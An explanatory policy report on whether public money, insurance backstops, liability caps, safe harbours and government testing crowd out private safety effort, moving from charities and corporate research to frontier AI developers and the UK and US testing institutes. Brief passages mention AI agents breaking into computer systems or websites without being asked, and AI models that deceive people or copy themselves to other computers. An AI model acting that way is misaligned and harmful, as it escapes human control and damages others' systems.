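Comparing charities that won grants with unsuccessful applicants, ideally those that narrowly missed out, avoids some of these problems. A British study followed 5,000 charities that applied to the National Lottery for grants between 2002 and 2005. Before the grants, successful and unsuccessful applicants had similar income trends. Afterwards, the winners' other income did not fall, and at medium-sized charities it rose slightly.

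In American states that use lottery revenue to fund education, donations to education fell by 8 percent compared with states without such funding. IZA World of Labor says that advertising may explain part of the drop, because some states heavily promoted what their lotteries did for schools. This fits the idea that donors respond to public money mainly when they know about it.

Donors can also take a government grant as a sign that a charity is worth supporting. In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, Heutel uses American charities' tax returns and finds strong evidence that government grants increase private donations. The increase is larger at younger charities, which donors know less about. Donors learn less from a grant to a well-known charity, so they have less reason to respond to it.

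### Charities that cut their own fundraising

Donations depend on the charity as well as its donors, because the charity decides how hard to look for money. Much like a firm with public help, a charity with a government grant still has to raise its own money but has less need to.

*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) examines the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002. These were mostly social service organisations, which received an average of $787,000 a year in donations and $905,000 in government grants. Because popular charities attract both kinds of money, Andreoni and Payne used variation in grants that was unrelated to a charity's popularity. This variation came from the seniority of each state's members of Congress, who can influence how much federal money their state receives.

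The main estimates imply that a $1,000 grant leads a charity to spend $141 less on fundraising. Each dollar of fundraising brings in about $5.64, so this cut reduces donations by about $800. Donors give about $40 more in response to the grant, so total donations fall by about $760. Counting the grant and the $141 saved, the charity has about $385 more to spend on its work.

These estimates suggest that practically all of the crowding out happens because charities fundraise less, not because donors notice the grant and give less. Charity managers may see fundraising as a necessary evil because it takes money from the charity's real work. Watchdogs also give poor ratings to charities that spend a lot on it. A grant lets managers do less fundraising.

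The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Given the statistical uncertainty, a $1,000 grant could reduce donations by anywhere from about $180 to $1,340. Excluding crime-related charities lowers the estimate to about $550, while adding environmental charities raises it to about $1,260. Congressional seniority predicts grants only modestly well, and a simple comparison without it finds no fall in donations. But an earlier study by Andreoni and Payne also found that charities cut fundraising after receiving grants, by $265 per $1,000 at arts organisations and $54 at social service organisations.

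Private effort may not return when the public money stops. De Wit and colleagues report that charities in the United States and Canada do more fundraising when they lose government support. In Germany, however, charities that lost public funding found it increasingly hard to raise money from any source. Funders often press charities to keep overheads low, which can leave the charities without the staff and systems they would need to replace a lost grant. A firm that closes its safety team because a public agency has taken over the work could similarly lack the staff and systems to resume it if the agency stops.

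### Public money and company research

Research spending resembles a firm's safety spending more than charity does, because companies pay for research mainly for their own benefit. But it is hard to tell whether public money changes what they spend. Public money will seem to increase private research if governments support industries that are already growing, and to reduce it if they support struggling ones.

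*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) uses defence spending to study how public research money affects private research. Military research budgets rise and fall with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government, and some industries are affected much more than others. When American defence research grew after September 2001, for instance, aerospace companies stood to receive far more than textile companies. If private research in aerospace then grows unusually fast, the public money is a likely cause.

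Data from 26 industries in 26 countries between 1987 and 2009 show that public research funding increased private research spending, an effect called crowding in. When the government paid companies in an industry 10 percent more for research, those companies spent about 5 percent more of their own money on research the following year. In American aerospace in 2002, about $3.0bn of public defence money led to an estimated $1.9bn of extra private research, or 64 cents per public dollar. French data also suggest crowding in.

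In theory, public spending on research can either increase private spending or replace it. A laboratory that a company builds for a government contract can also serve its commercial projects, which makes some of them worth doing when they weren't before. Public money may also help a company that can't borrow enough for research, and one company's discoveries may help others in the industry. But if aerospace engineers are scarce, a government project can draw them away from private ones. More spending on research might then raise wages instead of producing more research.

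The estimate is imprecise, and the true response to a 10 percent increase is probably between about 1 and 9 percent. Companies might also have done more research because they expected to sell more weapons. Moretti and colleagues tested this using defence purchases and military pay unrelated to research. These did not predict private research spending, which makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

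This evidence concerns public money paid to companies for research they carry out themselves. In the same data, public funding for research in universities and government laboratories had no significant effect on what companies spent. But an average effect close to zero can result from positive and negative effects that cancel out.

*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) separates three things that universities produce: scientific papers, patented inventions and people with doctorates. Using data on publicly traded American companies from 1980 to 2015, it estimates how companies respond when university work relevant to them increases by one standard deviation, a common measure of a typical difference. The estimates rely on changes in federal research budgets that depended on which politicians sat on the relevant congressional committees.

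| Increase in relevant university output | Companies' patents | Companies' scientific papers | Leading scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patented inventions | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| Doctoral graduates' dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Scientific papers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

This pattern fits the general rule. A finished invention replaces work a company might have paid its own researchers to do, while a plentiful supply of trained scientists makes company research cheaper. Substitution is only part of the explanation, though. Companies' profits also fell when universities patented more relevant inventions, probably because start-ups used the inventions to compete with them. Some companies may therefore have cut research because it had become less profitable, even though nobody had done the work for them.

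Papers may matter more in some industries than the table suggests. The published version of the study, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, finds that university science complements company research more strongly in the life sciences and among companies close to the technological frontier. Arora and colleagues also cite research by Azoulay and others, who found that an extra $10m of National Institutes of Health grants for an area of medical research led to 2.3 more private patents. A similar study of Department of Energy grants found that other inventors produced three more patents for each one by a grant recipient. Neither figure measures how much companies spent of their own money, and good public research could let them produce more patents with the same budget.

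Even the strongest evidence that public spending crowds in private spending is a limited guide to safety spending. Companies can often use public help to expand their research, because new discoveries let them sell more products. They have less reason to expand their safety work once the main risks are under control.

### Matching grants and rules against replacement

A government that wants to prevent substitution can make its money depend on how much the recipient spends. With a matching grant, the government adds a set amount for each dollar the recipient contributes.

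In the earlier plant example, the firm spends $3.47m on safety when it bears half the loss. If the government spends $3.47m on the same work, the firm stops spending and safety doesn't change. If the government instead offers to match the firm's spending dollar for dollar, each dollar the firm spends buys two dollars' worth of safety. The firm goes on spending $3.47m, the government adds the same amount, and total spending reaches the ideal $6.93m. Taxpayers pay $3.47m either way, but the match cuts the chance of an accident from 5 to 2.5 percent.

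The right match depends on how much of the loss the firm bears. If it bears a quarter, the right match is three public dollars for each of its own, and the firm then spends $1.73m and the government $5.20m. If it bears the whole loss, any match is too generous. A dollar-for-dollar match would cut the firm's own spending from $6.93m to $5.20m and raise total spending to $10.40m, well past the point where another dollar is worth spending. The government also has to check what spending it is matching, because a firm could collect public money by relabelling ordinary maintenance as safety work.

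Matching may work less well for donors than for firms. Suppose a donor spends $50 and a charity receives $100. With a rebate, the donor gives $100 and gets $50 back, while with a match, the donor gives $50 and somebody else adds $50. A donor who cares about the size of their own gift may prefer the rebate, and IZA World of Labor notes that warm glow, the satisfaction people get from giving, could make matches less effective for this reason. A firm that cares only about its costs and its accidents has no reason to prefer either.

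Another approach is a "supplement, not supplant" rule, which requires recipients to add public money to what they would have spent anyway. If the firm that bears half the loss gets $3m on condition that it keeps spending $3.47m of its own, total spending rises to $6.47m and the chance of an accident falls to 2.7 percent. Without the condition, the chance would stay at 5 percent.

Such a rule can work only if the recipient controls the spending that the government wants to protect. Andreoni and Payne make this point about charities. If donors give less because they have already paid through their taxes, a charity can't do much about it and may be unable to meet a rule that its total income must rise by the full grant. If donations fall because the charity has cut its fundraising, it can restore the fundraising. Andreoni and Payne propose requiring recipients to match part of each grant with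 new donations, because their estimates suggest that charities could comply. A firm could comply too, since it controls its own safety budget.

The harder problem is knowing what the recipient would have spent without the grant. Regulators usually have to rely on past spending, which becomes a worse guide each year. Suppose a growing firm spent $4m on safety last year and would have spent $7m this year. If it receives a $3m grant and keeps its own spending at $4m, its accounts will show no cut. But total spending will be $7m, the same as it would have been without the grant.

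Title I, an American programme that gives federal money to school districts with many poor children, has a rule of this kind, which requires districts to use the money to supplement state and local funding. In *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (2004), Nora Gordon tested whether they did, using the abrupt changes in grants that followed new census figures. At first, schools' spending rose along with their grants. But within about three years, local governments had reduced their own contributions enough to cancel much of the increase. They could do this without visible cuts by letting their own funding grow more slowly than it otherwise would have.

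## Public cover for the liabilities of AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have no equivalent of a state tank fund. If a court holds a developer responsible for harm its model caused, the developer pays most of the damages itself. Some people in the industry want the federal government to share these losses. The effect on developers' safety effort would depend on how much they already stand to lose.

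### What developers risk today

People have sued AI companies over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicides and murders, and over training on copyrighted work. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers that specialise in AI put the largest companies' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers sell cover, so they have an interest in high estimates.

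The lawsuits so far are a poor guide to what would happen after a serious accident. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that American AI litigation centres on intellectual property. When an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breaks into a computer system, the developer and the user who instructed it may share the blame. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle which of them pays, or how careful a developer has to be.

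Unclear liability law weakens safety incentives in much the same way as public cover. If a developer expects courts to hold it liable for three in ten of the accidents it causes, it expects to pay for 30 percent of the harm and leave the rest to the victims.

Private insurance currently covers very little of developers' potential losses. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models that pays up to $50m, which is 0.1% of a $50bn loss. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the Hindustan Times that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

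Ordinary business policies are also becoming less useful. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some specialist AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which would seem to rule out every frontier model.

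### Are developers judgment-proof?

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argued that AI developers are partly judgment-proof, so liability alone won't make them careful enough. His 2025 paper finds little evidence of ordinary judgment-proofness among the major developers. Both claims can be true, because whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm.

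Take an invented developer worth $300bn to its shareholders, and assume that damages it can't pay would cost them the whole company.

| Harm | Total loss | Developer's loss without public cover | Developer's loss if the public pays everything above $10bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over a chatbot | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Large accident | $50bn | $50bn | $10bn |
| Catastrophe | $3,000bn | $300bn | $10bn |

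This developer can pay for the lawsuit and the large accident in full. It is judgment-proof for the catastrophe, since it would pay only a tenth of the loss. But it still has more money at stake in the catastrophe than in the other two cases, so a backstop could reduce its safety effort most there. A precaution that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000 saves society $300m on average and saves the developer $30m. With public cover for losses above $10bn, it saves the developer only $1m. If the precaution costs $10m, the developer would take it today but drop it once it had the cover.

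Public cover would do less to weaken a developer's incentive to take care if a catastrophe would ruin the developer whatever the courts did, for instance because customers left or the government shut it down. It would also have less effect on a start-up worth $1bn, which, like the poor firm in the plant example, has little such incentive to begin with. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or collect damages. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against such risks.

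A government can also compensate victims without relieving the developer of liability. It could pay victims promptly and then recover as much as the developer can pay. In the table, this would fill the gap in the victims' compensation and leave the developer's losses as they are in the third column.

### Caps, layers and reinsurance

A liability cap limits what the developer owes, and the victims bear the rest unless the government compensates them. With a $10bn cap, the developer's losses would be the same as in the last column of the table. As with a deductible, the developer would gain nothing from an emergency shutdown system that limited the damage from an accident to $20bn instead of $50bn. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

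*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a structure like that of nuclear insurance. Private insurers would pay the first losses, the private sector as a whole would bear the lower layers, and the government would pay the excess. By committing in advance, the government could impose security requirements, require more transparency or charge premiums in return. The proposal describes the government as the third layer of the nuclear scheme, but under the Price-Anderson Act the government no longer promises federal money for commercial plants. A firm federal promise to AI developers would therefore be more generous than what nuclear operators have today.

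A middle layer shared by the industry could work better for AI than for nuclear power, because there are so few frontier developers. When about 95 reactors share the bill for an accident, the operator responsible pays about 1 percent of it for its reactor. If five developers shared the $50bn accident equally, the one responsible would pay $10bn, or 20 percent, instead of the full $50bn it would pay alone. The other four would each risk $10bn instead of nothing, so the arrangement would shift part of the incentive from the developer that can prevent the accident to four competitors that can only monitor that developer and object.

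Under public reinsurance like that for terrorism, developers would buy cover from private insurers, and the Treasury would repay most of an insurer's largest losses. The developer's incentive to prevent accidents would then depend on how much of the loss its insurer bears. Suppose an insurer sells a developer $5bn of cover, pays the first $500m of a loss itself and gets 80 percent of the rest from the Treasury. A $5bn accident costs the insurer $1.4bn. If the insurer bases its premium on its own expected losses, the developer saves only 28 cents in premium for every dollar of expected loss it prevents by making the accident less likely. The Treasury could restore the other 72 cents by charging the insurer a risk-based premium for the Treasury's share of the losses. It doesn't do this for terrorism, and Trout cites evidence that the American programme has produced more moral hazard among insurers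 than similar programmes abroad.

Still, 28 cents may be more than developers get now from insurance for large losses, because insurers sell them little cover. Insurers often run simulated tests of an AI model before they cover it, which provides an outside check on the developer. A backstop that persuades insurers to enter the market could increase this scrutiny while weakening the developer's direct stake in avoiding accidents.

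*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares six possible market structures and concludes that a government backstop like those for terrorism insurance could absorb the largest losses, but has the weakest political prospects for now because no AI disaster has yet pushed governments to act. The paper predicts that insurers will first tighten limits and exclusions, and that some customers will set up captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure.

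A government could also estimate what cover should cost before deciding whether to provide it. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The prices would be rough, but they would still show how large a subsidy a free or flat-rate backstop contained.

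Some people want public support for AI insurance for reasons other than safety. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants insurance to speed up the use of AI. That goal favours cheap cover, but premiums have to be high for careless developers if they are to encourage care.

### Safe harbours and California's SB 813

A safe harbour reduces a firm's liability if the firm meets a stated standard or passes a check. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one in which a developer could volunteer for oversight by a government-authorised private body. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm done by customers who misused its models. The victims could still sue the customer, who might be bankrupt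 or impossible to find, so in practice they would bear much of the loss.

Whether a safe harbour makes a developer safer depends on how much liability it faced before. Suppose misuse of a model causes $200m of expected harm a year. The safe harbour certificate requires $30m of safety work, which prevents $80m of the harm, and a further $20m of work would prevent another $50m. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes would do both. With a safe harbour, it would do only the required work, because the further work would no longer save it any money.

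Now suppose the law is so unclear that the developer expects to pay only 30 percent of the harm. Without a safe harbour, it takes neither measure, because the first would cost $30m and save it $24m, and the second would cost $20m and save it $15m. With the safe harbour, it can spend $30m on the required work and get a certificate that removes its whole expected liability of $60m. It therefore does the work, and expected harm falls to $120m. The safe harbour raises this developer's safety spending from nothing to $30m, although it reduced spending from $50m to $30m in the earlier case.

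Ball's argument is easier to accept in a world like the second developer's, where courts rarely make developers pay for misuse. If courts or Congress strengthened liability, the standard would have to rise too, or the safe harbour would start to hold safety back. His protection also covers only misuse by users, so it might not help a developer whose agent broke into a website without being asked. Ball wants several private bodies to compete, which could tempt developers to choose the most lenient, and he includes safeguards against that. Like any scheme that relies on outside evaluators, his depends on how good they are.

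California came close to adopting a safe harbour in SB 813, a bill sponsored by Fathom, where Ball was a fellow. An early version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified by an approved private body when the injury occurred. Victims could have tried to prove otherwise, so this protection was weaker than the one Ball proposed.

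The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer includes the presumption. Under its only provision on how audits affect lawsuits over harm caused by AI, the fact that a system was audited under a standard identified through the law "is relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law doesn't require developers to have an audit, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) summarizes the June version and lists neither the presumption nor the audit provision, so legislators probably added the provision in the final two months.

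A legal commentary, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, says that the meaning of the phrase is unclear but that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. The text doesn't specify whom the audit should favour. A companion law, AB 1405, requires audit reports to include remedies for any deficiencies the auditor finds. A victim could use such a report to show that the developer knew about a fault and didn't fix it. This risk may discourage some developers from volunteering for an audit, but it gives those that do a good reason to fix what the auditor finds.

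### A rescue that nobody has promised

A government might rescue a leading developer even if no law required it. Ball describes the services of frontier AI firms as a kind of digital infrastructure, and Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that a government cannot credibly refuse to bail out a critical industry, just as it cannot credibly refuse disaster relief. If developers and their lenders expect a bailout, they have the same reasons to be careless as a bank that is too big to fail.

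How careless a developer would become depends on whom the rescue protects. After a developer fails, the public needs its service to continue. A government could keep it running by selling the company's models and data centres to a competitor and leaving the shareholders with nothing. Shareholders who expected this would have as much to lose from the $50bn accident as before. Market discipline would still weaken, because lenders and business customers would have less reason to check whether the developer could survive such an accident. If the government instead lent the company money to pay its damages and let shareholders keep the company, they would also have less to lose.

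The evidence that expected rescues cause moral hazard comes from banking and may not fully apply to AI developers. A bank failure can start runs on healthy banks, whereas customers of a failed AI developer could often move to a competitor. The case for a rescue would be much stronger if switching took months, or if the developer failed because of an accident that made every developer's models look unsafe.

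### Charging developers for catastrophic risk

If no developer can pay for a catastrophe, the government could charge developers for the risk in advance. Trout's 2024 proposal would require every developer that trains a model above a certain size to buy an indemnity from the government. Size is measured by "effective compute", the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. The developer would pay a fee for each training run, based on the cost of various disasters and their estimated probability.

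If the $3,000bn catastrophe had a one-in-10,000 chance of resulting from a particular model, the fee would be $300m. Safety work that halved the chance would reduce the fee to $150m. Without the fee, a developer that could lose at most $300bn in the catastrophe would reduce its expected loss by only $15m through the same work. The fee therefore makes the developer act as if it could pay for the whole disaster. Trout accepts that for extinction risks the scheme amounts to a tax, because the government could not pay out either.

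Trout prefers this to the law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases whose harms are correlated with an uninsurable risk. He thinks Weil's proposal might breach constitutional limits on punitive damages. He also doubts that courts could estimate the larger risk consistently, and suggests that developers might find hiring good lawyers a safer investment than improving safety.

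The fee is hard to set because the probability is hard to estimate. Developers know the most about their models but have a reason to play down the danger. Trout would survey a large group of experts, including the developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Dražen Prelec published in 2004. It rewards honest answers to questions whose true answers nobody can check.

Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the payment for an answer is

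ln(share who gave the answer / share that respondents predicted)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. An answer earns more when it turns out to be more common than people expected. This favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately sees danger will expect more people to report danger than the rest of the group predicts.

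For example, suppose a type of model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If it is dangerous, 60 percent of experts will see warning signs in their own work, and if it is safe, only 20 percent will. An expert who sees warning signs should think the model is 75 percent likely to be dangerous. If everyone else answers honestly, the payments are:

| Answer | Payment if the model is dangerous | Payment if it is safe | Average for an expert who sees warning signs |
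|---|---|---|---|
| "High risk" | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 |
| "Low risk" | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 |

This expert does better by answering "high risk". By the same calculation, an expert who sees no warning signs does better by answering "low risk".

### Where the scheme could fail

A developer that pays the fee has a reason to understate the risk. If 100 people answer the survey and their average sets a $300m fee, one developer could lower it by up to $3m by reporting no risk. In the example, an expert who sees warning signs gains 0.30 points more by answering honestly than by lying, so the government would have to pay about $10m a point to keep that developer honest. Trout suggests either making such large payments or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second option, the developer's answers would still affect its competitors' fees, giving it a reason to exaggerate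 the risk. Trout sees this as a useful obstacle to collusion, but it could also distort the estimates.

Respondents do best by answering honestly only if they expect most others to do the same. Trout would therefore make independent experts the vast majority of respondents. That makes lying by developers less harmful, but it also dilutes the private knowledge that they were surveyed for. If five developers have found a serious fault and 95 outsiders have not heard of it, the average will barely move.

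The method also rewards honest answers, whether or not they are accurate. If experts share a mistaken belief, nobody can correct them, because there are no past catastrophes to show that they are wrong. Respondents are also supposed to predict each other's answers from their own knowledge. Trout would forbid them to run their own surveys just before the government's, but AI researchers already publish surveys and personal estimates of these risks, and it would be hard to keep respondents from seeing them.

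The most serious problem may be that the fee depends too little on the developer's own care. Trout rightly criticises the old nuclear indemnity for charging by a reactor's power output, but in his sample survey question he asks how likely a disaster is from an AI trained with a certain amount of compute. If the fee depends only on the answer, it rewards developers for training smaller models and does little for those that train large ones carefully. To reward care, the experts would have to judge each developer separately, and most of them would need much better information about its safety work than outsiders usually have.

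### When insurers make firms safer

Trout (2025) examines when private insurance might do the same job. Insurance causes some moral hazard, but insurers can also reduce harm by inspecting their customers, pricing risk, refusing careless firms or paying for safety research. If this reduces harm by more than moral hazard increases it, buying insurance makes a firm safer than liability alone would. This is most likely when firms were already taking too little care and insurers are able and motivated to reduce harm.

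Trout thinks frontier AI meets the first condition. Safety research is expensive, and much of the benefit goes to competitors. Developers are racing for customers, and young companies with confident founders tend to underestimate rare disasters. In his 2024 paper on insurance, he adds that the most successful developers may be those that underestimate the risks most, since they will invest most boldly. One developer's accident could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, and no single developer has enough reason to prevent that.

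The second condition is harder to meet. Trout's survey of the debate includes insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. He therefore doesn't expect the current market to solve the problem. He wants the government to make major developers insure catastrophic risks, preferably with a single specialised insurer that they own together. A monopoly has no competitor to undercut its prices or benefit from the safety research it pays for. He would also bar developers from relying on their own captive insurers, because a firm that insures itself gives no outsider a reason to check on it.

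In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for frontier AI developers. It would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool their safety research. This is close to what American nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island. The mutual would use the developers' own money, so it need not involve a public backstop.

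The mutual's success would depend on how well its members policed each other. Splitting the $50bn accident equally among five members would cut the responsible developer's loss by $40bn. Premiums that reflected risk, or the threat of expulsion from a compulsory scheme, could make up for this. But members might set standards low enough for all of them to meet, or make it hard for a new competitor to join. Nuclear operators rarely compete the way AI developers do, so they have less to hide from each other. A government regulator could require the mutual to publish its standards and admit any developer that meets them.

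Some of the main advocates of AI insurance would profit from it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose co-founder Rune Kvist has spoken publicly about gaps in AI companies' cover. Trout says the company did not fund his 2025 paper. His points about moral hazard rest on research that others can check, but his optimism about how well insurers could judge frontier AI deserves more caution.

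### The dispute over liability in late 2026

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give AI developers a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He argued that making them pay for the harm they cause was the best way to make them safe. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, some people in the industry have asked for a federal backstop, while others in industry and government oppose a liability shield for the reason Bessent gave.

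However, one of the requests that FedScoop connects with his remarks was much narrower. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked for a waiver for certain conversations between companies about safety. The waiver would presumably be from antitrust law, which Ball notes can prevent developers from sharing safety information. Such a waiver would not change a developer's liability to its victims.

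The administration's position soon became less clear. On 9 October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. In November, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least 12 months, so that companies would report them more readily. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this account to an unnamed official who described a private meeting. The advice concerns agency penalties, so it would not stop victims from suing.

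Reducing fines for developers that report their own incidents makes sense up to a point. Suppose a developer that reports an incident pays a $10m fine, while one that hides it has a 20 percent chance of being caught and fined $30m. Hiding costs $6m on average, so the developer hides the incident. If the agency waives the fine for reported incidents, the developer reports, but the fine no longer gives it any reason to prevent the incident. A reduced fine of $5m would also get the incident reported, and would preserve most of the $6m average penalty the developer faced when it hid incidents.

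Members of Congress have mostly proposed to increase developers' responsibilities. A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for victims to sue (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*), and senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A Senate draft would create a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two further bills rely on audits, reporting and fines (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*).

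| Measure | Status by early December 2026 | What it does to developers' liability |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Law | Makes an audit relevant evidence, but gives no immunity |
| September accord between the White House and AI companies | Voluntary agreement | Relies on internal and external auditors, with no legal duty to pay |
| Task force's advice on cyber incidents | Recommendation to agencies | Would limit agency penalties for a time |
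| House draft on lawsuits | Draft | Would make suing developers easier |
| Senate draft on unsafe models | Draft in September | Would create a duty of care and override state AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Would set audit and reporting rules and restrict new state ones |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Would allow fines of up to $20m a day for defying an emergency order |
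| Federal indemnity, reinsurance or compulsory mutual | Proposals by researchers and industry | Would share or insure large losses |

The politics may favour stronger liability in 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that such bills will be hard to pass, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. If Congress strengthens liability, developers will have more reason both to be careful and to ask for a public backstop. A backstop could then undo more care than it would under current law.

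## Public testing of AI models and developers' own testing

Governments test AI developers' models, though they don't yet insure the developers against large losses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine new models from the leading developers, often before release. The developers also test these models themselves, often for the same dangers. Public testing could therefore lead a developer to test less, as free inspections did for the tank owner, or it could find problems that give the developer's own testers more to do.

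### What the public testers do

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four kinds of risk for AISI to test. Criminals might use a model to attack computers or make weapons. A model might harm society, for example by manipulating people. Users might get past a model's safeguards. And people might lose control of a model that deceives them or copies itself to other computers.

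CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, and focuses on national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the parties have since renegotiated them.

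Both bodies get more access than ordinary users. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none, and AISI can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Testers can then measure what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. CAISI can also test in classified settings. According to AISI's founding paper, only governments can run some national security tests, because these depend on secret knowledge. Such tests don't displace a developer's own, since the developer couldn't have run them.

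Time is scarcer. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a first round of automated tests that takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the results look worrying, testers spend another week or two on more manual testing. They spend several weeks working with outside experts only if there is a large jump in ability or a bad result in the second round.

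Taxpayers fund both Britain's AISI and America's CAISI. AISI has £66m a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI will receive about $10m this year, according to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. At that article's exchange rate, AISI has nearly nine times as much money, although the largest developers are American.

AISI publishes reports on named models and sometimes works with CAISI, as in July 2026, when they jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the model Kimi K3. techUK (2024), a trade body, explained that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would leave commercial secrets and sensitive findings out of what it publishes.

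Developers give AISI access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Anthropic didn't let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before launching it in September 2026. Later that month, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from foreign testers until American officials had examined them. In October a British minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the government did not name them all.

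### Who remains responsible

AISI has refused from the start to certify models. Its founding paper states that it "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions" and that its tests will not designate any system as safe. It also makes developers responsible for devising and running safety tests. In October 2024 AISI wrote that the science was "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", and a few weeks later it called the companies "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". AISI has since grown a great deal, but in its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it was still "not seeking to mandate requirements".

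NIST describes what follows from CAISI's tests as "voluntary product improvements", so there too the developer decides what to repair.

Testing therefore remains part of developers' own safety duty, and they have committed to some of it in writing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that each policy in its original 2024 comparison relied on capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. A company can't know whether a model has crossed a threshold unless someone tests it, but the tester doesn't have to work for the company.

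### How public tests could displace private ones

Suppose a model has 100 hidden faults, and each would cost the developer $200,000 on average if it remained in the released model. The developer's own tests cost $5m and find 60 of the faults, which saves it $12m. Then a public institute starts testing and finds 70. If the faults each group misses are independent of those the other misses, the developer's tests now find only 18 faults that the institute missed. Finding those saves $3.6m, less than the tests cost, so the developer drops its tests. The institute alone finds more faults than the developer used to, but fewer than the 88 that both would have found together.

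As with the tank inspectors, the outcome is worse if the developer overrates the institute. If the institute has too little time and finds only 40 faults, a developer that has dropped its internal tests leaves 20 more faults undiscovered than before public testing began.

The value of a developer's own tests depends as much on how far they overlap with AISI's as on their quality. If both use the same tasks, even good tests by the developer may find nothing new. AISI writes that it looks for areas where it won't duplicate others' work. Its secrecy about methods may also help, because a developer that doesn't know exactly what AISI runs can't be sure which of its own tests are redundant. But this secrecy also makes it harder for the developer to learn from AISI.

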